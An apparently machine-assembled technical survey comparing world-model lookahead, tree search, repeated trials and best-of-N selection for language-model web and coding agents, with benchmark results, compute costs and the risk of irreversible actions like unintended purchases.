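# Lookahead with a learned world model versus tree search for language-model agents: compute, time and task success

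## How a language-model agent chooses its next action

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task by acting on something outside the conversation, such as a website, a terminal or a company's customer database. The model takes one small action, reads what happened, and picks the next, sometimes for dozens of rounds. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so researchers have looked for ways to let an agent test its options before choosing one.

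The most direct way for an agent to compare actions is to try one, look at the result, and go back if it looks bad. An agent can also attempt the whole task several times and keep the best attempt. Or a model can predict the result of each action, and the agent carries out only the one whose predicted result looks best. All of these methods take more computation than acting without comparing options, and some leave behind the effects of actions the agent rejected.

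### Instruction, observation, action

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) laid out a loop for web agents that later work has largely kept. The agent receives an instruction in plain language and an observation, which is the current page in a form the model can read. It responds with one action, such as clicking an element, typing into a box, scrolling, opening an address or going back. The agent then receives the updated page, and the loop repeats until it issues a stop action or reaches a step limit. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) stopped its agents after 15 steps and counted unfinished tasks as failures.

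The model can receive a web page as raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is the compact outline of a page's text and controls that browsers provide for assistive software. Elements in the tree are numbered, so if a line reads "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent presses that button by writing "click [1582]". *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) instead drew numbered boxes onto the screenshot, so that a model that reads images can refer to elements in the same way. Agents outside the web differ only in what they read and write. A coding agent reads terminal output and writes commands, while a customer-service agent reads messages and database replies and writes messages and database calls.

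The agent observes only part of the environment's state. An online shop's state includes its stock, the customer's saved cards and every past order, most of which is stored in a database that the agent cannot open. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) gives site database entries as the typical hidden part. Formally, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent receives only an observation $o_t = \Omega(s_t)$. Its action $a_t$ moves the environment to $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, and the agent then receives $o_{t+1}$. This set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

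The website computes the next page from $s_t$, but a world model, which predicts what the environment will show after an action without executing it, has access only to the observations. Two customers can look at identical product pages, press the same button and get different results because one of them has a card on file. A world model that has seen only the product page cannot distinguish the two cases, however well it was trained.

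### One page, three clicks

One of the VisualWebArena tasks is to buy the least expensive red blanket from a shop's "Blankets & Throws" category. Suppose an agent given this task is on the page of a red blanket that costs $24.99, and the customer is already logged in. The agent has three plausible clicks, which are its candidate actions. "Buy now" places the order at once with the saved card. "Add to cart" puts the blanket in the cart without ordering it. The "Blankets & Throws" link leads back to the category, where the agent could sort by price and find another red blanket for $17.99. The link is the right choice. "Buy now" is the dangerous one because it is an irreversible action, meaning the shop offers no way to undo it.

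A **reactive agent** reads the page and issues one click. A current model may first reason at length about all three buttons, which can help, but the agent doesn't check that reasoning against the shop. If the model chooses the $24.99 blanket because the price seems low, the customer gets the wrong one. This method uses the least compute of the four, at roughly one model call per step.

The other methods use a **value function** to judge how promising a page is. It takes the instruction and the observations so far, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the agent is to reach the goal. Koh, McAleer and colleagues built theirs by prompting a multimodal model with the task and the screenshots. An answer of "success" counted as 1, "not yet, but on track" as 0.5, and "failure" as 0. They sampled 20 answers and averaged them, so a page with eight "on track" answers and twelve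 "failure" answers would score 0.2.

A **tree search** would carry out the clicks, or at least the most promising ones. It presses the category link, scores the page that appears, returns to the blanket, presses "Add to cart" and scores the cart. It continues this way until a page scores high enough or the search reaches its page limit. A major strength of the method is that it scores real pages. But if the search tries "Buy now", it places an order. A researcher can erase that order by resetting a test copy of the shop, but on a real shop, going back to the product page doesn't cancel it.

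With **repeated trials**, the agent does the whole task from the start several times, say five, and either a value function picks the best run or the agent stops at the first success. Here too each run must finish before anyone can judge it, as Koh and colleagues point out, so a bad purchase has already gone through by the time the run gets its low score. In a live shop, five runs could buy the same item five times.

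How much repeated attempts help depends on how success is measured. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For a task that an agent solves 60% of the time, pass@5 is $1 - 0.4^5$, about 99%, while pass^5 is $0.6^5$, about 8%. An agent that averages 60% over tasks of varying difficulty falls between these two figures. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail customer-service tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the model solved some tasks almost every time and others seldom, and extra attempts help with the second group less than the 99% figure suggests.

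A **lookahead** agent predicts the result of each candidate action before it acts in the shop. For each of the three clicks, a world model describes what would appear: an order confirmation for a $24.99 blanket, a cart with one item, or a list of blankets with a sorting menu. A value function scores these descriptions, and the agent executes the click with the best score. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent of this kind that uses GPT-4o as both world model and value function, with the same scale of 1, 0.5 and 0. In the paper's illustration, the agent considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and searching for "Disk", then clicks "Electronics", which has the highest score, 0.8. The agent can still choose badly if a prediction is wrong. If the world model predicts that "Buy now" opens a page where the customer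 can review the order, the value function may well rate that click as on track, and the agent then makes the same purchase as the reactive agent, despite the extra model calls.

### Success, waiting time and the bill

The **success rate** is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. Agent benchmarks mostly check the outcome, not the steps that led to it. For the blanket task, Koh and colleagues' checker opens the customer's latest order, looks for the right product number and the word "Red", and returns 1 or 0. An agent that bought the wrong blanket scores the same as one that gave up and bought nothing, so the success rate understates the harm a careless method would do to a real customer.

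**Wall-clock time** is the time from the start of a task to its end. It includes the time spent running the model, loading pages and, for a tree search, returning to earlier pages.

Providers charge for language models by the token, a word fragment, and charge more for tokens the model writes (output) than for tokens it reads (input). *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a September 2026 list price for the open model Qwen3.5-27B of $0.195 per million input tokens and $1.56 per million output tokens. Agents read far more than they write. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks, Enomoto and colleagues found that a step with GPT-5.1 took an average of 6,720 input tokens when the page came as an accessibility tree and 56,653 when it came as HTML. If output costs eight times as much as input, as it does for Qwen3.5-27B, reading the HTML costs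 as much as writing about 7,100 tokens, while a click takes only a few. Reading the tree costs as much as writing 840 tokens. A model that thinks at length will write more than that, so its output will cost more than its input.

Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree raised the average input only to 7,446 tokens. When the agent also received the full pages from its last nine steps, the average rose to 39,011 tokens. Shortening the input can lower task success, though. The same GPT-5.1 agent solved 73.3% of the tasks from the longer HTML and 55.8% from the tree, while most of the weaker open models in the test did worse with the longer input.

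The same pattern holds for coding agents. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded eight models on 500 software problems and found that input drove the cost, because the agent sends its whole history back to the model on every round. Providers reduce this cost through caching, which means they charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. Even so, in a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this discounted text was the largest expense in every phase of the work. Costs are also hard to predict, since an agent's most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest run on the same problem.

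Agents should be compared on both success and cost. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists two agent programs that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same 300 tasks on live websites. SeeAct solved 36.7% of them for $246, and Browser-Use solved 40.0% for $1,577, which is ten more tasks for an extra $1,331. Runs with smaller models can cost much less. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a cost of about $25, or three cents a task, for a full run of WebArena's 812 tasks with the small model GPT-5-mini.

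### Where researchers test agents

Whether a method can return to an earlier state depends on the environment the agent runs in, and the common benchmarks in this field differ sharply in whether they allow it.

WebArena consists of 812 tasks on websites that the researchers host themselves, including a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store's back office. VisualWebArena adds 910 tasks that require looking at images, on a classifieds site, a shop and a forum. Both run in a sandbox, and Zhou and colleagues supply scripts that return the WebArena sites to their starting state. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that, without a manual reset, both benchmarks carry changes over from one task to the next, so an order placed in one run appears in the purchase history of the next. Their successor benchmark resets each of its 20 applications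 before every task. Its best agents, built on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, solved 62.3% of its 300 tasks in November 2026. Success rates on WebArena and VisualWebArena were 14.4% and 16.4% when they came out in 2023 and 2024, around the time of the 2024 tree-search and lookahead experiments.

Mind2Web, by Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, stored as saved pages. The agent predicts the next action in a recorded sequence and cannot leave that sequence, which rules out real search. Two later benchmarks use live websites. Online-Mind2Web, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and Mind2Web-Live has 104 tasks on 69 sites. Gu and colleagues ran their lookahead agent on both but left out tree search because nobody can reset the live sites. Live sites also change. When Xue and colleagues checked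 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks, 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions.

The remaining benchmarks all run in sandboxes. SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent one of 2,294 real bug reports or feature requests from 12 Python projects and runs the project's own tests on the result. Bai and colleagues took their 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each in its own container, a sealed software environment that a researcher can delete and start afresh. OfficeBench (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) has 300 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, email and calendars, also in a container.

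AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including a shop and a payment service, for about 100 fictitious people. *ProST* (2025) reports 750 tasks in AppWorld, and a program checks whether the agent completed each one by inspecting the final database. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a retailer or an airline, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Another language model plays the customer and may answer the same message differently if it is sent again, so restoring the database does not guarantee the same conversation.

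In AppWorld, an agent can press "Buy now" to see what happens because no real money is spent. In a live shop, it has to decide before it clicks. It can predict the result with one or two model calls, whereas trying the click requires loading a page, judging the new page and having some way to undo the order. If prediction takes less compute and time than trying the action, how much does the agent save, and what does it lose in task success?

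## Tree search and repeated trials in the real environment

How much lookahead with a learned world model can save depends on the method it replaces. For web agents, the usual comparison is the tree search that Koh and colleagues released in 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It tries actions on a working copy of a website and backtracks when they don't help.

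### Best-first search on a website

The search keeps a list of pages it could visit next, which computer scientists call the frontier. Every page on the list has a priority, and the search always takes the page with the highest one, hence the name best-first search. On a test copy of the blanket shop, the list would at first hold only the page of the $24.99 blanket. The search then repeats these steps:

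1. Take the top page off the list, bring the browser to it, and score it with the value function.
2. If the score is the highest so far, remember this page as the best one.
3. Stop if the score reaches a preset threshold, or if the search has now scored 20 pages (the search budget).
4. Otherwise, unless the page already lies five actions deep, sample 20 outputs from the model, count which actions they propose, and keep the five most frequent.
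5. Carry out each of the five and put the resulting page on the list. Its priority is the score of the page it came from.

In step 4, each output contains a short chain of reasoning that ends in an action, and the sampling is random enough for the outputs to differ. Of the 20 outputs, nine might end in a click on the category link, six in a click on "Add to cart", three in a click on "Buy now", one in scrolling and one in typing a query. All five actions then become branches. This makes the method dangerous on a live site, where it would click "Buy now" just because three of the 20 outputs ended in that action.

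Step 5 gives a new page its parent's score, because scoring it immediately would require more moving back and forth between pages. The search keeps going deeper as long as the scores stay high enough. Suppose the blanket page scores 0.5, so its five successors, including the category page and the cart page, join the list at 0.5. The search visits the category page, which scores 0.6, and the five pages reachable from there join the list ahead of the cart page. If all five turn out to score 0.3, their own successors join at 0.3, and the search returns to the cart page, which is still listed at 0.5.

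When the search stops, the agent goes to the best page it found and commits to the actions that lead there. A new search then starts from that page with an empty list. The budget of 20 applies to each search, and a task can include several searches. To limit costs, Koh and colleagues ended every task after five committed actions.

The browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed, so the list stores each page as the sequence of actions that leads to it from the start of the task. To return to a page four clicks away, the program resets the site to its starting state and repeats the four clicks. This restores the page faithfully, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge that it adds a lot of time.

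### What the search gained, and what held it back

These results are for 2024 models. On all 910 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o solved 18.9% without search and 26.4% with it, both under a five-action limit. An agent without search that could take 30 actions solved only 19.8%, so the gain did not come from more steps. On WebArena, search raised success from 15.0% to 19.2%. AgentOccam, for which other researchers reworked the model's input, solved 43.1% of WebArena tasks without tree search.

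Weaker models gained more from search in relative terms. Llama-3-70B's success rate on VisualWebArena rose from 7.6% to 16.7% with GPT-4o as the value function that scored the pages, and to 13.5% with a weaker open model in that role. Search helped most on medium-length tasks, which a person would solve in four to nine actions, raising success from 12.7% to 22.2%. On tasks that take a person ten actions or more, success rose from 10.2% to 14.9%, and a five-action limit prevents the agent from completing many of them.

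Koh and colleagues reran the method on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, changing one or two settings at a time to find out which part mattered. This subset was easier than the full benchmark, so scores on it are higher.

| Setting | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 24.5% |
| Budget of 5 pages | 32.0% |
| Budget of 20 pages (the standard setting) | 37.0% |
| One action deep, 3 branches | 26.0% |
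| One action deep, 5 branches | 32.0% |
| Two actions deep, 5 branches | 35.0% |
| Three actions deep, 5 branches | 35.5% |
| Value function: one GPT-4o score | 28.5% |
| Value function: average of 5 GPT-4o scores | 32.5% |
| Value function: average of 20 scores from the open model LLaVA | 30.0% |
| Value function: the benchmark's own checker | 43.5% |

With 200 tasks, a single task is half a percentage point, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. Larger differences are informative. A search that looked one action ahead and compared five options gained 7.5 points. The full search gained 12.5, so looking further ahead added less than the first step did.

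The value function mattered at least as much as the size of the tree. Scoring each page once instead of 20 times cut the gain over no search from 12.5 points to 4. A single score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model may well score the same page differently the next time, so a search that relies on one score is guided partly by noise.

Replacing GPT-4o's scores with the true checker raised success from 37.0% to 43.5%. A different value function could do better still, because the checker returns 1 for a finished task and 0 for everything else, so it can't steer the search towards a promising page. The gain means that in some tasks GPT-4o's scores made the search pass over a correct result, or led it away from one it could have reached.

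### Search that plays every attempt to the end

The other common design is Monte Carlo tree search. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to language-model agents as LATS. Best-first search can stop at any page with a high score, whereas LATS follows a path until the task ends in success or failure, then uses the outcome to correct its estimates of all the states along that path.

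LATS starts each round at the root of the tree and walks down, at each level choosing the successor $s$ of the current state $p$ with the highest value of

$$V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the current estimate of how good $s$ is, $N$ counts visits, and $w$ sets how much the search favours less-visited options. Suppose the search has visited a state 11 times, its first successor ten times and its second once. With $w = 1$, the bonus is about 0.49 for the first successor and 1.55 for the second. The search therefore chooses the second unless its estimated value is lower by more than about 1.06.

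At the end of the walk, the model proposes several actions, five in most of the experiments. LATS carries them out and scores each result by combining the model's own rating with a measure of how often it proposed the same action. LATS then follows the best-scoring branch to the end of the task and averages the outcome into $V$ for every state on the path. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, which it reads in later rounds.

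An agent finishes a task in the simulated store WebShop by buying something. LATS could make up to 30 such purchases per task, which only a simulation allows. Zhou, Yan and colleagues justify returning to an earlier state by noting that many language tasks only require pasting the earlier text back into the prompt. That works for a question-answering agent, whose Wikipedia searches change nothing, but would not work for a shop with a real order database.

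On 50 WebShop instructions, GPT-3.5 bought a fully correct item 28% of the time when acting reactively and 38% of the time with LATS. On 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, LATS raised accuracy from 32% to 63%. After each HotPotQA answer, the agent learned whether it was correct, which greatly helps any method that gets 50 tries.

### Running the whole task again

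Repeated trials only require the ability to restart a task from the beginning, without building a tree or returning to an intermediate state. They take a few forms, which differ in how the agent uses a failed attempt.

The simplest method is to retry until one attempt succeeds. This requires a way to recognize success, such as a program's test suite. In benchmarks, researchers often use the hidden checker and report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. An agent in real use has no hidden checker and must choose among its k attempts itself, so pass@k is an upper limit on its success rate.

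An agent can also retry with written reflection. After each failure, the model writes down what went wrong and reads that note before the next attempt. Zhou, Yan and colleagues compared LATS with several methods, including Reflexion, the best-known version of this approach. On WebShop, Reflexion solved 35%, against 32% for the best of 30 ordinary runs and 38% for LATS. The notes were often too generic to help there, and with 50 instructions the gap between the highest and lowest scores is only about three purchases. The differences were large on HotPotQA, where the best of 50 ordinary runs solved 38%, Reflexion 51% and LATS 63%. Even the best of 250 ordinary runs reached only 42%.

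The last form is best-of-N, where the agent completes N runs and a judge picks one. Koh and colleagues tested it with the same GPT-4o agent and value function as in their tree search, which makes the comparison fairly clean. The success rate of best-of-N levelled off at about 30% after around seven runs. Five runs used roughly as much model compute as a tree search with a budget of five pages, but the tree search did better, at 32.0%. That is only four tasks out of 200 above the 30% plateau, so the stronger evidence for tree search is that it kept improving, up to 37.0% at a budget of 20, while extra runs stopped helping.

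One likely reason is that the agent commits to a single action at each step of a run, so a mistake on the second page spoils the run. Tree search can drop that branch and continue from the first page. If this explanation is right, returning to a good intermediate state should work better than starting over, especially on long tasks where the agent does much good work before the mistake.

### Going back against starting over

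In October 2026, Graviet and Shah tested that idea with coding agents in *Returning to Development States*, and starting over clearly worked better. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They saved snapshots of the whole machine, including its files, installed packages, databases and running programs, instead of replaying actions.

They chose five tasks of medium difficulty, fixed the plan in advance, and repeated each task five times, giving each method one million tokens per repetition. The retry method split the tokens across three fresh runs. The branching method made one run from the start, saving snapshots along the way, and if that run failed, it launched up to two new agents from the most promising snapshots. Retrying succeeded in 17 of 25 repetitions and branching in 6. Retrying did better on all five tasks, with leads ranging from 5 successes against 1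 on a task about Git branches to 4 against 3 on extract-elf.

Branching did rescue four failed runs in the main test, three of them on extract-elf. In a follow-up on that task, 67% of failed runs succeeded after a restart from a snapshot, while fresh retries succeeded 38% of the time. On another task, regex-log, the recovery rate was 13%. Graviet and Shah attribute the overall loss to four problems.

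- The first run and its successors shared one budget. A first run that got too few tokens left poor snapshots behind, and the later agents often ran out before they finished a repair.
- A snapshot preserves mistakes as faithfully as progress. A new agent that found a plausible but wrong program on the machine tended to keep editing it instead of reconsidering the approach.
- The new agent inherited the machine but knew nothing of what its predecessor had learned about it. One such agent used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, where a successful fresh run needed about 90,000 over 11.
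- The program that chose the snapshots had little to go on. It looked at signs such as edited files and test activity, and early versions ranked the installation of a package, or an agent's claim to have finished, as strong evidence of progress.

The last problem resembles the one that limited the web search, where the agent could also go back but couldn't tell well enough where to go back to. The lost understanding matters less on a website, because a web page shows most of what the agent needs to choose its next click, while a half-repaired software project shows the next agent much less.

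Five tasks and one small model provide limited evidence, and most of the progress in these tasks was stored in ordinary files. Graviet and Shah did not include best-of-N judging as a baseline, so the retry figure presumably counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts passed. Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the snapshot software, so the main result is more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

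The one task where snapshots won calls for more caution, because the authors built it for that purpose. Its checker required a database outside the project's version-controlled files. From a half-finished state, with 200,000 tokens left, agents that inherited the full machine succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts. Agents that started clean, or inherited only the code changes, never succeeded. On extract-elf, where the code held most of the progress, restoring the code changes or replaying the earlier commands was enough to succeed on all four attempts.

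### Carrying over what the agent learned

One way to preserve the first agent's understanding is to pass it to new runs as written notes. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, combining the notes with best-of-N. The agent makes 16 independent runs of a task, and the model condenses each into a short summary of what it tried, what worked and what failed. The model then compares the summaries in a tournament, voting eight times on each pair, until four are left. Sixteen new runs start on clean machines with those four summaries in the prompt, and a second tournament picks the final answer.

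All five models in the test improved. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 47.0% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 4.4 percentage points on the first benchmark and 12.3 on the second. Much of the gain came from selection alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, picking one of the first 16 runs by tournament raised Terminal-Bench success from 40.6% to 54.6%, and the full method raised it to 56.8%.

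Selection worked better when the model compared summaries of the runs instead of the full records, which are long and full of irrelevant output. Comparing the summaries in pairs worked better than showing the model all 16 at once. More votes also helped, with diminishing returns from about eight.

The usefulness of the notes depended on the runs behind them. On SWE-bench, Opus solved a problem in 0.1% of the new runs when none of the four chosen runs had solved it, and in 99.2% when all four had. So the second round mostly made the agent more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The number of problems that Opus solved in all 16 runs rose from 209 to 350 out of 500, but the number it failed in all 16 also rose. In the second round, Opus did solve a few problems that it had failed in all 16 first runs.

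This takes a lot of compute. The two tournaments involve 27 pairings, or 216 votes, on top of 32 summaries and 32 full runs. The later runs are shorter because the agent doesn't have to explore as much. On SWE-bench, Opus needed an average of 14 steps instead of 41. The two rounds still take about 22 times as many agent steps as a single run, for a gain of 6.7 points.

In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta, one model switches between two roles. As the worker, it does part of the task and saves the result with a short description. As the navigator, it reads the descriptions of all the saved points, picks one to continue from and writes an instruction for what to do there. The navigator makes this choice without a fixed rule or numerical score. For coding, the program restores the saved files along with the conversation that led to them, so the worker doesn't have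 to rediscover how the project works.

Li and colleagues trained small models in this way with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. On 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require finding and combining several documents, a model with four billion parameters answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 41.5% when the same model was trained as an ordinary reactive agent. Reading documents doesn't change them, so the environment doesn't need to be restored.

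They also tested whether repeated trials could close the gap. TreeFlex made 30.4 document searches and reads per question. Five runs of the reactive agent made 27.0 in total, and a majority vote over their answers was right 44.0% of the time. With eight runs, the vote was right 44.8% of the time. The eight runs largely repeated one another, together opening only 5.3 different documents per question. Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in other search agents in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, where parallel runs raise costs by repeating tool calls.

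The coding results are harder to attribute to tree search. On SWE-bench Verified, a nine-billion-parameter TreeFlex model solved 54.9% of the problems, while FoldAgent, which delegates subtasks to temporary side branches and keeps only their reports, solved 43.3%. But with a better prompt and no extra training, FoldAgent solved 49.5%, against 51.1% for the untrained TreeFlex, and the comparison did not include a plain reactive agent. Training also reduced the share of TreeFlex runs that returned to an earlier saved point from 43.0% to 12.2%, even as success rose. At least on these tasks, much of the benefit may come from keeping the conversation short and well organized. TreeFlex took 29.3 minutes per run, against 6.4 for the trained FoldAgent.

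### Picking the best run

Every method that produces several finished runs needs a judge to choose among them, and the value of the extra runs depends heavily on the judge's quality. One coding agent in *SWE-World* (2026) solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with a single run. When two existing judge models chose among eight of its runs, success rose to 59.4% and 59.6%. With a third judge, which predicts a detailed test report for each run before giving a verdict, success reached 68.2%.

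More runs may not improve accuracy when an ordinary judge chooses among them. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), such a judge picked among runs of Nemotron 3 Ultra on the same benchmark. Its choice was correct 62.2% of the time with four candidates and 61.6% with eight, which took 25.7 million tokens per problem, including the judging. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy rose slightly, from 66.2% to 67.6%. More runs make it more likely that at least one is correct, but they also give the judge more chances to pick a wrong one.

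Software researchers have been looking for ways to avoid full runs. Mao, Lei and colleagues say in *EGSS* that the two main obstacles to using large sets of runs in practice are their cost and the lack of a reliable way to pick the best one. In the *SWE-TRACE* (2026) method, a model scores candidate actions as the agent works, and the agent drops the weak ones before spending much compute on them. This brings best-of-N closer to a lookahead agent, which also compares options before committing to one. Judging is also a weak point outside software. According to *TEX* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents found two bottlenecks, a limit on the context they can use and a gap in verification.

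### Votes and trees on the web

The search by Koh and colleagues samples 20 outputs and counts the actions they propose before it visits any new page. An agent could stop there and carry out the most common action, without trying out alternatives or backtracking. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain from this voting with the open model gpt-oss-120b. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one sample per step to 43.2% with ten, and was 43.0% with 20. Tokens per task grew from 96,000 to 1.8 million.

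On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, success fell steadily as the number of votes increased, from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with 20. Lee and colleagues think that votes for the same action split across different wordings, even though they used a model to group equivalent actions.

They then added another call to the same model, which acts as an arbiter that reads the page and the competing actions and chooses one. With five samples per step, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. But the arbiter sometimes overruled the majority when nearly all the samples agreed. On WebArena-Lite, 46.9% of runs where this never happened succeeded, compared with 35.0% of runs where it happened at least once.

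Lee and colleagues call the arbiter only when the vote is close. They measure this by the margin, the share of votes for the leading action minus the share for the runner-up. If four of five samples press the same button, the margin is 0.6, and the agent may press it without calling the arbiter. If the votes split two, two and one, the margin is zero and the arbiter decides. With the best of several cutoffs for a close vote, this method solved 47.9% of WebArena-Lite using 405,000 tokens per task, while plain voting with five samples solved 42.4% using 460,000. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the method solved 45.6%.

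This is a demanding baseline for tree search because it raises success without trying anything on the website. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence on what a tree adds to an agent that is already strong. WebOperator, which runs on GPT-4o, solved 54.6% of the full WebArena benchmark with a search budget of 20 steps for the whole task, 42.7% with 10 steps and 24.4% with 5. Koh and colleagues reached 19.2% with up to 20 pages in each search.

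Much of that difference has little to do with search. Dihan and colleagues took the other systems' results from those systems' papers, and WebOperator's underlying agent is far better than the one from 2024. They also added WebOperator's components in stages, testing on 155 tasks from WebArena-Lite. The reactive agent they started from solved 74. Restricting it to actions that were possible on the current page, and checking each action for errors before carrying it out, raised that to 83. Proposing several varied actions at each step and merging the duplicates raised it to 85.

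Adding a plain tree search at that point lowered the number to 80. Tree search helped only with two further changes. The first was a better rule for choosing the next action, which favours safe, reversible actions early on and postpones risky ones and those that would end the task. This raised the number to 91. The second was a more careful way of backtracking, which raised it to 93.

To go back without resetting the whole site, WebOperator jumps to the nearest earlier page that it can reopen by its address and repeats only the few actions after that, such as scrolling or filling in a form. It does this in a second browser tab and compares each page with the one it saw before. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged. After an action that changes the site's stored data, it discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current one.

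WebOperator went back at least once in about 40% of the tasks it solved on the full benchmark. On the 155 tasks, the complete system solved ten more than the reactive agent with error checks, and it generated an average of 31.3 actions per task, compared with 8.7 for that agent.

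## Lookahead with a learned world model

Lookahead replaces the trial clicks of tree search with predictions, so it works only if the predictions are good enough to distinguish right actions from wrong ones.

### Planning with a model

The idea is much older than language models. In 1990 Richard Sutton published Dyna, in which an agent learns a model of its environment from real experience and practises on that model between real actions. Sutton used the imagined steps to train the agent to make better choices over time.

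Model predictive control uses the model at the moment of decision. Engineers developed it for industrial plants, where trying out a bad setting is expensive. The controller simulates several courses of action over a fixed number of steps (the horizon), scores them, and carries out only the first step of the best one. Then it measures what really happened and plans again. Gu and colleagues built their web agent on this scheme. With a horizon of one step, it comes down to

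$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \; \text{score}\big(\text{sim}(o_t, a)\big),$$

where $o_t$ is the current page, sim predicts the result of action $a$, and score rates that prediction. Because every plan starts from a real page, prediction errors don't pile up from one step to the next. That is no help if the first step places an order, since the correction then arrives after the purchase.

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used a language model as its own simulator. Their method, RAP, prompts the model to propose a reasoning step and then predict the resulting state. Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, illustrate this with BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle, and with math problems, where the new state contains the conclusions reached after a derivation step. RAP explores these predicted states with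 Monte Carlo tree search and does not interact with an outside environment, whereas LATS uses the same search on real states.

BlocksWorld has a few fixed rules and a fully visible state, so a model that applies the rules correctly can predict the next state exactly. On a shopping site, the next page depends on a database that the model can't access.

### Can a language model predict a click?

Before building a world model, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, tested whether existing language models could recognize the result of an action on a web page. They had people record the correct actions for 100 WebArena instructions. Each model was then given a page, the correct action and two possible next pages, one the real result and the other a similar-looking page from the same session. Four leading models of 2024 picked the real one 54.75% of the time on average,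 compared with 50% for guessing, and people did far better.

In a second test, the model had to pick the correct action from ten. GPT-4o did so 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% of the time when it also saw the page each action led to. Knowing the true results therefore raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but models of the time mostly lacked that knowledge. The 73% suggests that with a perfect one-step world model, GPT-4o would still choose wrongly about a quarter of the time in this set-up.

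### The WMA agent

Chae and colleagues then built the WMA (world-model-augmented) agent, which chooses each action in four steps:

1. The agent's language model produces 20 outputs, and the program keeps the three most frequent actions.
2. For each of the three, the world model reads the instruction, the current page and the action, and writes a short description of what would change.
3. A value function reads each description and scores it.
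4. The agent executes the action with the highest score, reads the real page and starts again.

The sampling comes from Koh and colleagues' tree search. In the blanket example, the WMA agent would also consider clicking "Buy now", but the shop would receive an order only if the agent chose that action.

The world model and the value function are separately trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, so a developer can add them to an existing agent without changing the agent's own model. The value function learned from Mind2Web's recorded tasks, where the third step of a ten-step task counts as 0.3. The WMA agent solved 13.5% of WebArena tasks with this value function and 12.7% with a prompted GPT-4o-mini in its place. Without lookahead, the GPT-4o-mini agent solved 9.4%.

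In a separate test, the agent solved more tasks when it had more candidates to choose from. It solved 7.1% of tasks with one candidate, which left it no choice, 17.1% with three and 20.5% with nine.

### Training a model on what changed

To train the world model, Chae and colleagues needed many transitions, each made up of a page, an action and the page that followed. WebArena has only test tasks, so they had a language model write 870 new instructions for the same websites, and GPT-4o-mini attempted each one several times. After removing duplicates, they had 14,200 transitions.

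Chae and colleagues saw two problems with training a world model to predict the next page itself. An accessibility tree in their data takes up about 4,000 tokens, so generating one takes a lot of time and compute. Most of those tokens also repeat the previous page, so a model can get nearly all of them right by copying and learn very little about what the click did.

They therefore trained the model on the difference between the two pages. A program pairs up the elements of the old and new page using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall matching between two lists. Two elements make a good pair if they have the same name and role and sit at nearly the same position. The program then lists which elements the site updated, deleted or added, and a language model rewrites the list as a short description. If a customer puts the blanket in the cart, for example,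 the shop's menus, footer and product text stay the same, and the target might be "The cart now contains one item, and a message confirms that the blanket was added". When the new page is much longer than the old one, the program skips the matching and gives the language model the whole new page to describe.

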